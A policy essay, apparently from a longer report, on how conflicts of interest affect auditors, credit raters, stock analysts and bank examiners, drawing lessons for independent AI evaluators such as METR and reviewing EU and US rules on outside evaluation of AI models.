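An auditor that kept a company's books would later have to check its own work, and one that earned large fees from recruitment or legal advice would have more to lose by upsetting the client. Auditors may still sell other services, including tax advice, if the audit committee approves them in advance.

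According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Credit ratings provide some evidence that long relationships can be a problem. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

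Rotating auditors regularly may not be enough, however. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three consecutive years at a factory, and many of their reports were still false. Losing a customer does little to make an auditor stricter if the next customer also wants a lenient one.

#### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision. Before that, audit firms reviewed one another. The PCAOB's inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits, and the board can fine a firm or stop it from auditing listed companies.

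The effect of PCAOB inspections is hard to measure within the United States because they cover every firm that audits listed companies. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, instead studied the foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB was supposed to inspect all of these auditors, but some foreign governments refused to let it in. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the next year and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

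Clients dislike such warnings, so inspection may have made auditors more willing to upset the companies that paid them. Both groups of auditors took fees from the companies they audited, so a difference in who paid cannot explain the result. But the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed from the others in ways that also affect audits. Lamoreaux found the same pattern in countries with and without their own audit regulator, which makes it less likely that domestic regulation explains the result. Some of the additional warnings may also have been wrong, since an auditor who fears inspectors has a reason to be too cautious.

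PCAOB inspections seem to have improved even audits the PCAOB was not responsible for. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality...?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries. The companies were not listed in America but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Audit quality improved after an auditor's first inspection, on top of any improvement from the threat of inspection. The auditors had probably changed their general methods, not just their work on audits the PCAOB could inspect.

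Investors also appear to have trusted company accounts more. The inspection system reached American companies at different times, and *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used those differences to study its effects. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings once a company's auditor was subject to inspection. This is evidence that investors had more confidence in the figures, though the figures may not have been more accurate.

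### Choice, payment and re-checking

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | Rival agencies, rarely |
| The Senate's 2010 plan | A board with an investor majority | The issuer | The board, at least yearly |
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
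| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges |
| American company audits since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | The PCAOB |

The argument against letting the examined company choose its examiner is strong, but no study here tests that change alone. The Gujarat experiment shows that random assignment can be part of a successful system. Random assignment may be less suitable where an examiner needs a long time to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which would make sense for an AI evaluator who has to learn how a developer's internal systems work.

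According to evidence from bond ratings, examiners become more generous when the examined company pays. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed, and the gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. But companies that pay the examiner usually choose it too, so the separate effect of payment is uncertain. Egan-Jones's ratings suggest that the new payer's interests can also matter. A pool that pays a fixed fee avoids this problem only if the people who run it have no stake in the findings.

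**Re-checking** the examiner's work has the best evidence of working without the other changes, because inspected auditors seem to have improved even though companies still paid them. The re-checker needs the skill and authority to judge the work. DBRS points out, for example, that American law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of a credit rating or the methods behind it. Re-checking also has to happen often enough for examiners to expect it. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors could lose their certificates for false reports, but the regulator barely looked at what they submitted.

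## Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. This may be because disclosing a conflict costs much less than re-checking an examiner's work or changing who pays for it.

An evaluator can disclose the conflict of interest, a record of past verdicts, or the evidence behind a particular verdict. In several experiments, disclosing a conflict made advisers more biased, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A record of past verdicts is more useful because it shows readers roughly how much to discount the next one. Evidence lets readers check a verdict themselves, but the main American rule on financial analysts' honesty requires analysts only to sign a statement that they believe what they wrote.

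### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied how disclosure affects both advisers and the people they advise. They divided 147 students into guessers and advisers. The guessers estimated the value of six jars of coins, seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser.

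Guessers could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more, up to $5.50, when it was too high. If a guess was $4.20 too high, the guesser earned $1.00 and an adviser with this conflict earned $5.20. For about half of the conflicted advisers, the guesser saw a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser was paid.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

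| Average | No conflict | Conflict, no disclosure | Conflict, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled conflicted advisers' exaggeration. Their suggestions rose by $4.00, but the average gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The guessers made larger errors and earned less, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

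Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call "moral licensing". They may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect guessers to apply. Guessers find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, described in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 112 students saw a misleading figure before answering questions on topics such as the population of the United States. Telling them that someone had chosen the figure to push their answers up or down made no significant difference.

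The coin experiment had a flaw. People tended to underestimate how much was in the jars, so an inflated suggestion sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off than without it.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew the prices of similar homes nearby, and their private estimates were fairly accurate. Each guesser kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it. This time guessers discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, but still not enough, and they earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it. In the last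 two rounds, guessers learned the true price of the previous house, but this did not noticeably help them.

### Experiments where disclosure worked better

Guessers in these experiments could not turn to another adviser or punish a dishonest one. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) gave 101 student "investors" more power. Each investor's adviser earned more if the investor overestimated the value of a risky asset, but only if the investor put money into it. Some investors could also spend 10 points to have their adviser fined 25 points for bad advice.

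| Average bias in the advice, in points | No fines | Fines possible |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 20 | 20 |
| Disclosure | 15 | 10 |

Disclosure alone did not make advisers more biased, perhaps because a suspicious investor could walk away. When fines weren't available, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict refused to invest, while everyone who didn't know invested. The drop in bias from 20 to 15 could have been due to chance, but disclosure and fines together halved the bias. Few investors needed to use the fines, and only 15% of those who knew about the conflict chose to punish bad advice. Advisers had to give their advice before finding out whether they would be punished.

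Investors still adjusted too little for the remaining bias. They did better mainly because their advisers had become more honest.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) also discusses experiments by Koch and Schmidt, who found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation. Cain and Banker object that dishonesty was unrealistically easy to prove in both sets of experiments. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who suggested a number outside it was plainly lying. Real advisers can usually say, often truthfully, that they made an honest mistake.

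Cain was defending earlier work, but the objection is a good one, and Church and Kuang acknowledge that fines would be less of a threat if investors couldn't tell bias from bad luck. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, this one with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the bias worse. They think requiring disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

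### Which investors discount conflicted advice

Cain expected disclosure to help experienced investors, who know how much to discount an analyst's advice, more than ordinary people. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, found this kind of difference on the New York Stock Exchange between large trades, which mostly come from institutions, and small ones, which mostly come from individuals.

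Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small investors took analysts' ratings literally, buying after a "buy" and trading as usual after a "hold". Large investors treated the ratings as too optimistic, trading as usual after a "buy" and selling after a "hold". Large investors also discounted positive ratings more when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares, but small investors did not. As a result, small investors earned less than they could have expected to.

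Companies already published the names of their underwriters, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. Small investors may not have looked, or may not have realised what the connection meant. A note in the analyst's report would help investors who hadn't looked, but it wouldn't show them that "hold" often meant "sell".

### Publishing the share of buys and sells

A brokerage's past ratings show how generously it rates stocks. The NASD rule on analysts, which the SEC approved in May 2002, requires each research report to state what percentage of the brokerage's ratings are buy, hold and sell. A brokerage with its own labels, such as "outperform", has to translate them into these three categories.

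Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006) studied how the percentages of buy, hold and sell ratings changed over time in *Buys, holds, and sells*. They used 438,000 recommendations from 463 investment banks and brokerages, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. The share of buys rose substantially from 1996 and peaked in 2000, when 74% of ratings were buys and 2% were sells. It then fell steadily from the middle of that year.

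Barber and colleagues think the publication rule was partly responsible for the fall. A brokerage that has to print "74% buy, 2% sell" on every report has a reason to change its ratings. But the fall began almost two years before regulators approved the rule, after internet shares had started to crash, so the rule could at most have added to it. Regulators were also separating research from investment banking at the time. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* notes that analysts still tended to be optimistic after 2002.

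The percentages are useful to readers even if they don't change what analysts write. Shares upgraded to "buy" by brokerages that rarely gave that rating went on to do better than shares upgraded by brokerages that gave it often, by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month. Shares downgraded to "hold" or "sell" did worse if the brokerage often said "buy" than if it rarely did, by 0.46 points a month.

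For example, suppose 30 out of 100 shares will do well, and two brokerages both rate all 30 as buys. One issues 40 buys in total and the other 74. A buy from the first has a 75% chance of being right (30/40), while a buy from the second has a 41% chance (30/74). A reader who knows the two totals can allow for the difference without knowing about either brokerage's conflicts.

This requires a rough idea of how many ratings should be favourable. It is very unlikely that 74% of shares deserve a buy rating while only 2% deserve a sell rating. But if an AI evaluator judged the risk from every model to be low, all of its verdicts could be right.

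### Why frequent results make a record more useful

Comparing an analyst's forecasts with reported quarterly earnings can reveal bias fairly quickly. Suppose an analyst covers 15 companies and makes 60 quarterly forecasts a year. The forecasts are 1 cent per share too high on average, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 4 cents. After two years, the average error has a standard error of about 0.37 cents (4/√120), so a 1-cent bias would stand out. In practice it might take longer, because a recession can make many forecasts wrong at once.

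Verdicts on rare disasters are much harder to check. Suppose an evaluator says that each of 20 models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true figure is 3%. The chance of no catastrophe would be 54% (0.97²⁰), compared with 82% (0.99²⁰) if the evaluator were right. So if none of the 20 models caused a catastrophe, readers would learn very little about whether the evaluator was too lenient.

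AI evaluators can still build a track record on smaller questions that another team can re-test, such as whether a monitoring system catches most attempts to evade it. A good record would be some reason to trust an evaluator's judgement on larger questions, though the evaluator could be careful about claims that others can check and lenient about the rest.

### What analysts have to sign

A detailed research report lets readers compare the rating with the argument for it. The SEC warned in 2003 that a rating that contradicts the analysis could violate antifraud law. But readers can't tell from the report whether the analyst believes the argument or has left out doubts.

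The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), known as Regulation AC, deals with this by requiring two signed statements in every report:

1. The report accurately reflects the analyst's personal views about the company and its shares.
2. Either none of the analyst's pay is related, directly or indirectly, to the specific recommendation, or some of it is. In the second case, the analyst must state the source, amount and purpose of the payment and warn that it may have influenced the recommendation.

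A brokerage that distributes a report without these statements breaks the rule. Only the analysts mainly responsible for the report have to sign. Supervisors may still ask for changes, as long as the analyst agrees with the final version.

Regulation AC allows analysts to be paid to cover a company and doesn't require them to disclose pay that depends on how accurate their views turn out to be. The required statement about pay also doesn't cover access. An analyst who fears that a company's managers will stop returning calls can truthfully sign that no pay depends on the recommendation.

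The statement about personal views does cover that analyst, if the fear leads the analyst to publish a rating they don't believe. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Analyst Issued Stock Rating Inconsistent With Personal View* (2016) describes such a case. In March 2012 Charles Grom, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, hosted meetings between investors and executives of the retailer Big Lots, and became worried by how cautious the executives sounded. He spoke to several hedge funds about the company, and four of them sold all their shares. The next day he published a report that repeated his "buy" rating, with the required signature.

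Grom later told colleagues that he had been "trying to maintain, you know, my relationship with them". He paid a $100,000 penalty and accepted a one-year suspension, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case is unusually direct evidence that an analyst withheld a downgrade to protect access. The signature did not prevent this, but it gave the SEC a specific false statement to punish him for. The SEC also needed a record of what Grom had said in private, and the penalty came almost four years after the report.

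Regulation AC can do little about analysts who have persuaded themselves that their biased recommendations are right. According to figures Cain cites, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron rated it a buy or strong buy less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Many of them may have believed their ratings, and if so, they could have honestly signed the statement that Regulation AC later required. The SEC (2024) estimates that the statements take one minute per report, which leaves analysts little time to question their own views.

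### When disclosure changes the advice

Disclosure works best when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first repeated the earlier result, using a grid of dots that only advisers could see in full. Advisers who could not avoid the conflict overstated the number of dots by 29 on average without disclosure and by 92 with it.

The researchers then let a new group of advisers choose between earning $5 if the other person's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option created a conflict of interest, and 63% chose it without disclosure, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%. Most of those who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason, and on average they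 earned less than those who accepted it.

Having to disclose payments from developers might similarly persuade some AI evaluators to decline them. But evaluators would still need access, and the experiments suggest that disclosing this dependence could even make them feel freer to be lenient.

Disclosure can also change behaviour when someone can prove and punish a false statement, as the SEC did with Grom. Otherwise it is mostly a warning, and readers need something to compare the advice with. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Professional investors can make that comparison with rival analysts' reports and years of past ratings.

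A bare statement that an evaluator relies on a developer for access probably won't help the evaluator escape the conflict of interest, or help readers judge whether the verdict is slightly too kind or badly wrong. Readers would learn more from specific admissions, such as METR's statement that it had avoided comparing four developers, because these show where the report may be too favourable.

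## Can examiners who work inside a company stay independent?

AI evaluators who work in a developer's offices spend their days among the people they judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pointed to a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic made the same comparison a month later when it announced METR's access.

Like bank examiners, AI evaluators can work inside the companies they examine, but bank examiners have legal powers that AI evaluators lack. Even with these powers, bank examiners have sometimes deferred to banks they could have punished, or found serious problems without making the bank fix them.

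### What bank examiners can do

Examiners visit most American banks every 12 or 18 months to read records, review loans and question managers. The largest banks have resident examiners, who work there all year. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, so the bank cannot restrict them to selected documents or approved interviewees.

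The examiners work for public agencies, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Some agencies depend on fees from the banks they supervise. A bank cannot withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it can sometimes change its legal status and move to another regulator. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Countrywide, a mortgage lender that changed regulator in 2007. One of its existing regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely, and another had criticised a risky type of mortgage.

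An examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. A poor rating can raise the price of the bank's deposit insurance and block a merger. The bank and the examiners must keep the rating confidential, partly because a bad one could cause depositors to panic.

If the bank has problems, examiners can start by getting its written promise to fix them. If that fails, their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, and it can also remove the bank's senior managers or end its deposit insurance, which few banks could survive.

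METR has none of these powers and stays at Anthropic only with its permission, which is why Gyges rejected the comparison. Anthropic had even more control over some of METR's recent work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but the veto gave Anthropic a power that banks lack over their ratings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation, which could make their access more secure.

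AI evaluators may have one advantage over bank examiners, who must keep their findings confidential. METR can publish its conclusions, while outsiders usually discover that a bank examiner was too lenient only after the bank has failed.

### Two examiners at the same bank

The ideal test of whether an examiner is lenient would have two examiners rate the same bank on the same day without conferring. American law created something close to this. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rating scale. They alternate on a fixed schedule, so there is no reason for a bank to be in worse shape when the federal examiners arrive.

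Agarwal and colleagues used these turns to compare ratings from 1996 to 2010:

| Rating changes | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Downgrades at banks the Federal Reserve (the Fed) shared with a state | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at banks the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) shared with a state | 60% | 40% |
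| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital, when federal examiners were in charge. Some began adjusting their books in the six months before the federal examiners came, which would have hidden part of the difference in toughness.

The counts alone can't show whether state examiners were too soft or federal ones too harsh, but other evidence favours the first view. Banks that got worse ratings from federal examiners than from state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap went with a 40% higher chance of becoming a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. Banks also didn't lend less during federal turns, as they might have if federal examiners had been needlessly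 strict. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because chance did not decide which banks had large gaps.

American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. The researchers' employers are a reason for caution about who was right, but they matter less for the number of downgrades, which comes from official records.

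#### Why state examiners were softer

State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap between state and federal examiners by about 50%. Agarwal and colleagues think state regulators wanted to protect local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

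In their 2013 draft, Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation. They had written in the abstract of an earlier version that industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates, could explain some of the differences. The difference in ratings held up, but the change of view shows how much the explanation depends on the choice of measures.

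Fees could also have contributed to state examiners' leniency. These examiners were particularly lenient with large banks, which pay state agencies higher fees. The Fed and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. But large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily move to another regulator, so the fees may not be the reason.

The study shows that examiners with similar powers can reach different verdicts because their employers care about different things. An AI evaluator whose staff or funders want a developer to succeed might be lenient in the same way, even if the developer never threatened its access. The study can't show what working inside a bank does to an examiner, because the examiners visited the banks instead of being stationed there, and the banks were mostly small and healthy.

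### Do examiners do favours for future employers?

Many people suspect that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for one. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, wanted to ban regulators for life from joining institutions they had regulated.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used 34,064 careers from a professional networking website to test whether regulators trade leniency for private-sector jobs. If they did, fewer of them should have moved to the private sector when their agencies were punishing banks heavily. More of them moved at those times, and even more people joined the agencies. The pattern held when the researchers compared states in the same year, so the national economy does not explain it.

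Lucca and colleagues think the facts better fit "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator, learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. This could give them a reason to make the rules more complicated, but not to enforce them gently. The study of alternating examiners is consistent with this explanation, because the states whose examiners most often took jobs in finance were tougher than other states.

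Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is rough. A bank that has just received an order needs staff who understand it, so hiring could rise after a crackdown even if some examiners had done favours. Most of the profiles also came from people who had worked at the Fed, which employs many economists and other staff who never examine a bank. Totals can also hide individual cases. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Cohen, which found that American communications regulators who later joined the industry voted more in its favour during their final year in office.

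So the record doesn't fit a simple story of favours for future jobs, but it can't rule out that particular examiners did them.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed and delivered a confidential report in 2009.

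Beim described an organisation where staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and where the search for consensus weakened their findings. Many of those interviewed thought supervisors deferred too much to banks, and so looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One said they had seen capture set in after only three weeks on the job.

The New York Fed then reorganised its supervision and hired outside specialists to challenge the resident teams. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused.

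The New York Fed categorically rejected Segarra's allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had dismissed her for poor performance and that several people review an examiner's conclusions before they become final. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the law protecting whistleblowers did not cover her complaint, so the ruling did not settle whether she had been right about Goldman.

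Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, the head of the examination team at Goldman described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman about the deal, a colleague worried that the questions might put Goldman on the defensive and discourage it from volunteering such information in future.

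Stock analysts have much the same fear, although the examiners, unlike analysts, could legally demand Goldman's documents. That right is most useful when examiners already know what to ask for. They may still need someone at the bank to mention a deal they have never heard of.

The extracts are a small part of the recordings, and experienced managers can have good reasons to overrule a new examiner. But Beim had heard similar complaints from other staff two years before Segarra arrived, so her account can't be dismissed as one employee's grievance.

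### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. A dedicated team from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had been examining it. Seven weeks after the failure, the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, published the Fed's own review, which found that the examiners had seen many of the problems.

The bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 examiners had listed six weaknesses in how it managed its access to cash, yet they kept rating this area satisfactory. In 2022 they marked down the bank's management and began work on a written agreement to make the bank improve, but they still hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed.

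Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the danger and failed to make the bank act quickly enough. Staff said that a policy change at the Fed had led them to gather more evidence and think harder about the burden on banks. Pressure to be lenient can therefore come from an examiner's own superiors, even without a threat from the bank.

Since July 2022, Barr had led supervision at the organisation he was reviewing, and his review put much of the blame on policies from before that date. But GAO reached a similar conclusion about the delays, so that finding is harder to attribute to Barr's choice of emphasis.

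The warnings were confidential, so depositors didn't know about them. Publishing them might have made the bank fix its problems earlier, but it might also have started the run earlier. Publishing a critical report on an AI developer carries less risk of a run, because the developer has no depositors who can all demand their money at once.

### Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside review

Rotation is meant to replace examiners before they grow too close to a bank. The Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally move the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years. There is little direct evidence that rotation makes examiners tougher, and each new team has to learn how the bank works. Silicon Valley Bank got a new team in early 2021 because it had grown past a size threshold, and that team took about a year and a half to issue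 its first full set of ratings. The finding that states with more experienced examiners were less lenient is another reason not to move examiners too often.

**Cooling-off periods** make examiners wait before joining a bank they have supervised. Congress introduced a one-year wait for senior examiners in 2004, after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank took a job there. Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money. In 2016 the Fed widened the rule to cover more of its examiners.

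Neither study of the revolving door tested a cooling-off rule, but both give reasons to keep such rules narrow. Regulators already struggle to keep staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the most educated tended to leave soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on moving could make it harder to attract good people. Making examiners wait a year before joining a bank they examined removes the most obvious temptation and leaves other jobs open. Even this could seriously restrict AI evaluators, because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

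**Review by staff from elsewhere** is better supported by evidence. State and federal examiners used to oversee the same banks every year, then began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision did not change, and found that once the turns began, ratings became more generous and banks held slightly less capital. A second examiner thus seems to have kept standards higher, at least when that examiner was the tougher of the two and had the power to act.

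The Fed has used this idea at the largest banks since 2009, when it began running stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. Staff from across the Fed compare the results, so a resident team's opinion of its own bank is no longer the only one. Segarra was brought in to provide this kind of challenge and lasted seven months, so an outside reviewer needs protection as well.

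These remedies might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, whose examiners found the problems but did not act on them in time. American law already forces regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, but this bank's reported capital looked healthy until the run. GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring regulators to act on other warning signs too, which would give examiners less room to wait. An embedded AI evaluator has a harder problem, because it can only report a danger and hope that the developer or a government acts.

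| Feature | Resident bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Work among the company's staff | Yes, all year | Yes, though some agreements last only weeks or months |
| Can see any record | Yes, by law | No, the developer sets the limits |
| Company can end their access | No, but it may be able to change regulator | Yes, or it can let the agreement run out |
| Who employs them | A public agency | A nonprofit or a private company |
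| Can order changes or impose penalties | Yes, through their agency | No |
| Who sees the findings | The bank and its regulators | The public, after any redactions |
| Wait before joining the company | One year for senior examiners | Only if an agreement or employer requires it |

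## What do laws and standards require of AI evaluation?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, appoint its own experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. American rules are much weaker. California makes large developers disclose to what extent they involved outside evaluators, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. In both cases the developer chooses the evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see.

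The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Must there be an outside evaluator? | Who chooses it? | What access is guaranteed? | Is retaliation barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | No, but the Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission | Whatever the Commission reasonably requests, including source code | No specific ban, but a developer that refuses access can be fined |
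| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | "Adequate" access, information and time | Partly, for evaluators of released models |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No | The developer | None | Only for some of the developer's own employees |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No | The developer | None | Not for evaluators |
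| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes | The developer | None specified | Not mentioned |

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, partly by attacking them as an adversary would, but developers may do all of the evaluation themselves.

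Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to run its own evaluation to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. The office can also run one to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. When the Commission asks for access, it must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

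The Commission may send outside experts, who must be independent of every AI developer. These experts would have no reason to fear losing access, because the developer did not invite them and can't send them away. It is less clear who would qualify, because many of the people best able to do the work belong to organisations that receive free computing from several developers. The Commission would have to decide whether that makes them dependent.

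The Commission may evaluate a model but does not have to, so most models could reach the public without an official evaluation. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it may never cover a model that a developer uses only internally, which is the use that worries Apollo Research. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

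### The EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025, after consulting developers and many others. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the code, or by some other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with outside evaluators.

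Under that chapter, independent external evaluators must test a model for systemic risks in addition to the developer's own tests. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases:

1. The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment.
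2. The developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Developers might use the second exception often. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A developer can also influence whether its search for an evaluator succeeds, since it judges who is qualified and decides what terms to offer. But it must justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, which makes it harder to rely on the exception for every model.

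Under the code, evaluators are supposed to get adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the test, this can include a version of the model with few safeguards, its raw reasoning and its internal calculations, though the developer may consider security risks. Developers and evaluators can easily disagree about what is adequate. Soon after signing the code, Anthropic gave the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a week instead of the code's 20 business days. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on these models, so the next few evaluations will be a better test of how effective the code is.

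#### A partial ban on retaliation

The code comes closest of the documents here to banning retaliation against outside evaluators. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings.

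In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but this procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The developer may delay publication longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing would make the risk materially worse.

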